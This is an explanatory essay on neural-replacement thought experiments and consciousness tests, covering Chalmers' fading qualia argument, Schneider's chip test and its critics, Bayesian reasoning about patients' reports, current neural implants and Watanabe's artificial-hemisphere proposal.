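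Schwitzgebel gives a similar explanation of how Joe could be wrong. He supposes that people introspect with a brain module that queries other areas, such as whether the visual cortex is producing an experience of red. If surgeons have replaced the visual cortex with chips, the module gets the same answer as before, whether or not there is any experience of red. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. Even someone with good eyesight could think the tree was green.

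Real introspection is probably far less neat than this, as Schwitzgebel says, so he also considers a different arrangement. Perhaps the person experiences whatever the module represents, so that replacing other areas couldn't mislead her. The surgeons could then put the module itself on a switch, as in the dancing argument. The living module and the silicon one would produce different colours, but each would represent its colour to the rest of the brain in the same way, so she would have no concept or memory with which to register the difference. Something like this may already happen with very similar shades. If a maroon looks slightly different after a blink, most people have no way of noticing. Schwitzgebel accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because a change from red to green is far bigger.

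Chalmers could reply that people learn about their own experience differently from how they learn about trees. A chain of causes links a tree to a person's judgement about it, and something can interfere with that chain. On some views of introspection, the judgement "I am having *this* experience" contains the experience itself, so there is no chain between them to interfere with.

That would protect Joe from one mistake. If his experience is tepid pink and he thinks "I am having *this*", he is right, because "this" picks out the pink. But he also judges that his experience is bright, that it contains many different shades, and that it is just like the experience he had yesterday. Those judgements compare or classify his experience, so they can be wrong even if the experience is part of them. So the reply doesn't show that Joe is impossible.

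Block and Schwitzgebel have shown that if Joe's experience faded, we could explain why he didn't notice, but they haven't shown that it would fade. Their explanation makes Joe somewhat less implausible, although anyone who thinks silicon can't preserve experience still has to accept that a thoughtful man could be wrong about nearly everything he is feeling.

### Schneider's chip test

In *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes using introspection to test whether microchips can support conscious experience. She imagines a patient having a microchip put in place of part of the brain that underlies conscious experience. If the patient feels no different afterwards, and neuroscientists check carefully and find no change in how her mental life feels, there is reason to think that microchips might support conscious experience.

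Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, set out the longer version, which goes as follows:

1. The surgeons suppress the activity of a small part of the brain and let a chip take over its work. The part has to be smaller than anything that the competing theories regard as the crucial basis of consciousness, so that she doesn't lose all her experience at once.
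2. The patient introspects and says whether any of her experience has gone or changed.
3. If it has, the surgeons stop. If it hasn't, they replace another part.
4. If they replace the whole brain and she never detects a loss, the chips have passed.

Schneider thinks the chips wouldn't be exact functional isomorphs of the tissue, because silicon is bound to differ from neurons at a very small scale. She says we don't know whether it could match them at a larger one. One failure would be weak evidence, since the engineers might have made a bad chip. But if designers tried for ten years, with silicon, carbon nanotubes and anything else they could think of, and patients always reported deficits, she would take this as strong evidence that microchips can't support experience. A pass would show only that a machine made of such chips could be conscious if it also had the right architecture, which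 might include counterparts of working memory, attention and the brainstem.

Udell and Schwitzgebel think that Schneider's test has an *audience problem*. People who already believe that chips support experience don't need the test, while doubters think that a person with an entirely silicon brain might say "Yes, I'm still conscious" and be wrong. Because of that doubt, Schneider doesn't replace the whole brain at once and ask. But doubters then need a reason to trust what the patient says when her brain is 40 or 80 per cent silicon.

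Even if introspection is infallible, the patient's reports might not reveal the line. Someone who believes introspection is infallible will say that the fully silicon person has no experience to introspect, so her words must come from some other process. That process might have begun producing the patient's words partway through the operations. If introspection is fallible, she might be introspecting and getting it wrong. Replacing the brain slowly wouldn't prevent this, since people sometimes miss a gradual change that they would have noticed if it had been sudden.

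Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with thirst. Suppose a chip replaces the area that normally produces the experience of thirst. When the patient asks herself whether she is thirsty, the chip sends the signal that the area would have sent, and after careful thought she concludes that she still feels thirsty. Schneider accepts that somebody could build "sham" chips to cheat the test, but thinks it would be difficult and unlikely. The thirst example shows that an engineer who honestly set out to copy what the area did would produce the same result.

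In a 2024 post, Schwitzgebel applies this criticism to the fading argument. We trust Dave's reports about his experience, but the people Chalmers hopes to persuade don't yet trust Robot's. We could extend our trust from Dave towards Robot, or our distrust from Robot towards Dave, and it isn't clear how far to go in either direction.

Chalmers has a partial answer, because his principle is about conscious beings. He says that if Robot has no conscious experience, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. So it is consistent to distrust Robot and trust Joe, who is conscious. But this justifies trusting Joe only if any rational, conscious person is a good judge of their own experience, whatever their brain is made of. All the evidence for that comes from people with ordinary brains.

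The criticism defeats the chip test as a way of persuading doubters. It does less damage to the fading argument, which doesn't treat Joe's words as evidence. Chalmers argues that Joe would have to be extraordinarily wrong, which remains uncomfortable to believe even when we can explain how the mistake would arise.

### What could a report show?

If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, we know before the operation what the patient will say. The effect on our beliefs is easy to state with Bayes's rule. Let *K* be the hypothesis that she keeps her experience, *L* the hypothesis that she loses it, and *R* her report that nothing has changed:

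*P*(*K*|*R*) / *P*(*L*|*R*) = [*P*(*R*|*K*) / *P*(*R*|*L*)] × [*P*(*K*) / *P*(*L*)]

With a perfect functional match, *R* is equally likely on either hypothesis, so the fraction in the first bracket on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Repeating the operation on a thousand patients wouldn't change them either.

With imperfect chips, we can't be certain in advance what the patient will report, so her report can be evidence about whether she has kept her experience. Suppose, for illustration, that patients would report no change 90 per cent of the time if they kept their experience and 60 per cent of the time if they lost it. A report of no change is then 1.5 times as likely if the patient has kept her experience, and someone who had thought both outcomes equally likely should become 60 per cent confident that she has.

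But this works only if whatever removes her experience also tends to change what the chip sends to the rest of her brain. Someone who thinks the material alone would cause the loss, however well the chip worked, has no reason to expect such a change, so for them the fraction is still 1.

A report that something has changed would be evidence that the replacement was imperfect. Suppose that a patient with a chip in her visual cortex says that everything has gone grey. She wouldn't have said this with the original tissue, so the chip must have affected the rest of her brain differently. Her report can't show that a chip with the same effects on the rest of her brain as the original tissue would also have left her seeing grey, because a patient with that chip would never say so.

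The ten years of failure Schneider imagines would therefore be good evidence that chips can't do what neurons do, as Cao and Godfrey-Smith believe, but not much evidence that experience would be missing even if chips could. The exception is the view, suggested by an anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post, that experience isn't physical but has physical effects. If that were true, a chip without experience might send the wrong signals however carefully engineers had copied the neuron's physical mechanism, and we should expect persistent, unexplained failure. Most philosophers and scientists, however, think that physical events have only physical causes.

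The table shows how we might interpret several results when surgeons replace part of the visual cortex.

| What happens | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An exact match, and she reports no change | Nothing new about experience | Whether she still sees consciously |
| An inexact match, and she reports no change | The differences don't affect her judgements | Whether they affect her experience |
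| She says she is blind and can't tell colours apart | The implant isn't doing the visual work | Whether the chip or its connections are at fault |
| She says she sees nothing but guesses colours well | The implant does some visual work without supporting normal reports | Whether she has lost the experience or only her access to it |

The last result would resemble blindsight and would probably cause the most excitement. To find out which property of the tissue the implant lacked, scientists could add properties one at a time until normal reports returned. The experiment would be useful, but each successful addition would again change what the implant did for the rest of the brain.

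Udell and Schwitzgebel also see a more modest use for the chip test. Someone who cares about the brain's organisation at an intermediate scale, as supporters of integrated information theory do, might worry that a whole-brain replacement would behave normally but work quite differently inside. Replacing one part at a time could help reveal such differences, because each new part has to work with the old ones around it, and the patient's reports would then be a check on the engineering.

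An outside observer with a perfect brain scanner would be no better able to find the line than the patient. She could record every signal and confirm that the chips matched the neurons, but she would need a theory of consciousness to infer what the patient felt. Kleiner and Hoel's argument about substitutions suggests that such a theory is hard to test. If it is indeterminate whether the patient has any experience, there may also be no correct yes-or-no answer to find.

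### What do existing implants show?

Surgeons already connect electronics to the nervous system, and the patients' reports are the main evidence that the devices work. The cochlear implant is the most successful of these devices. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells turn vibrations into signals for the auditory nerve. The implant does this with 12 to 22 electrodes. A processor behind the ear divides sound into frequency bands, and each electrode stimulates the part of the nerve that normally responds to its band.

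The implant has so few electrodes that it is far from an exact replacement, and users can tell. Many can follow speech in a quiet room, but music often sounds poor. Some people have an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other. The hearing scientist Michael Dorman and his colleagues have played altered recordings to the normal ear and asked these people which sounded most like the implant. This is an unusually good test of a change in experience, because the same person can compare both versions directly. It works because the implant sends the brain different signals from those a healthy ear sends.

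Even a perfect cochlear implant would leave the auditory nerve and the whole brain in place. People can also imagine or dream of sounds without input from the ear, so hardly anyone thinks the experience of sound arises in the hair cells.

Electrodes in the visual cortex come closer to the tissue that matters. In 2021, a team led by Eduardo Fernández reported on a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, who had an array of 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulation made her see spots of light, and with several electrodes active at once she could recognise some letters. But the array made her own neurons fire and replaced none of them, so the result shows only that an artificial source can cause visual experience in living cortex, which almost everybody on both sides of the dispute already accepts.

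Memory prostheses copy some of the brain's internal processing as well as its inputs. In the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1, whose firing pattern helps to store new memories. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a prosthesis on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded both areas while the patients looked at an image and later picked it out from several others. They used these recordings to build a mathematical model that predicted the CA1 pattern from the activity in CA3, then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patients studied new images. Short-term memory improved by 37 per cent, and recognition of the images in a later test improved by 35 per cent.

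An earlier rat experiment by Theodore Berger's team was more like a replacement, because the model took over part of a job that the animals' own cells could no longer do properly. A drug disrupted the hippocampus while the rats were doing a memory task, and stimulation based on a similar model restored some of their performance.

These results are impressive, but they concern memory. In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides of his brain, and for the rest of his life he could hardly form new memories of events. He could still see, talk and feel pain. So an artificial hippocampus could work perfectly without helping to produce any experience of the present moment. The patients in the human experiment also still had their own hippocampal cells.

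Researchers don't know which tissue is *sufficient* for any experience, so they can't yet test a replacement for it. Damage to the visual cortex can remove sight, which shows that sight normally needs it, but nobody has shown that the visual cortex could produce an experience without the rest of the brain. Lamme's theory and global workspace theory disagree about whether it could.

### Joining an artificial hemisphere to a living one

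The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed avoiding this problem by replacing half a brain. Each hemisphere's visual cortex handles the opposite half of what a person sees. A bundle of about 200 million fibres, the corpus callosum, provides the main link between the hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards a patient may be unable to name an object shown on her left, although her left hand can pick it out. Many researchers conclude that each hemisphere then has its own visual experience, though others think there is still only one subject.

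In Watanabe's test, an artificial right hemisphere replaces the living one and exchanges signals with the left through the fibres that connect the two. The person then reports what she sees when she looks at a scene, using her living left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. If she sees only the right half, the artificial hemisphere has added nothing to her experience. If she sees the whole scene as a single view, Watanabe concludes that the artificial hemisphere is producing its own experience and that this has joined hers.

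The test depends on three assumptions. First, one hemisphere must be enough for a conscious person. This is well supported, because people who have had a whole hemisphere removed or disconnected are conscious. Second, the experiences of the two hemispheres must be able to merge through the fibres between them. Third, merely receiving information about the left side of the scene must not be enough for the left hemisphere to produce an experience of that side, or a sincere belief that it is having one.

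The last assumption is the doubtful one. If the artificial hemisphere sends exactly the signals that the living one would have sent, the left hemisphere will say that it sees the whole scene, and we know this before anyone switches the machine on. Watanabe can answer that the left hemisphere of an ordinary brain also depends on signals from the right to report on the left side of a scene, and we believe those reports. But we already accept that there is experience in the right hemisphere of an ordinary brain. Someone who doubts that chips have experience will compare the living hemisphere to the person looking at the red tree, who has good eyesight but is misled by the light.

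The proposal has an advantage over the final stages of the chip test. A complete living hemisphere makes the report, so nobody can object that the speaker may have lost consciousness and be merely producing words. We would learn more if the engineers built the artificial hemisphere to process vision in its own way, without copying the signals that normally cross the corpus callosum, because nobody could then be sure of the report in advance. If the woman said that the left side of the world had come back, we would know that the machine had given her living hemisphere what it needed to make that judgement, but we still wouldn't know whether the machine itself felt anything.
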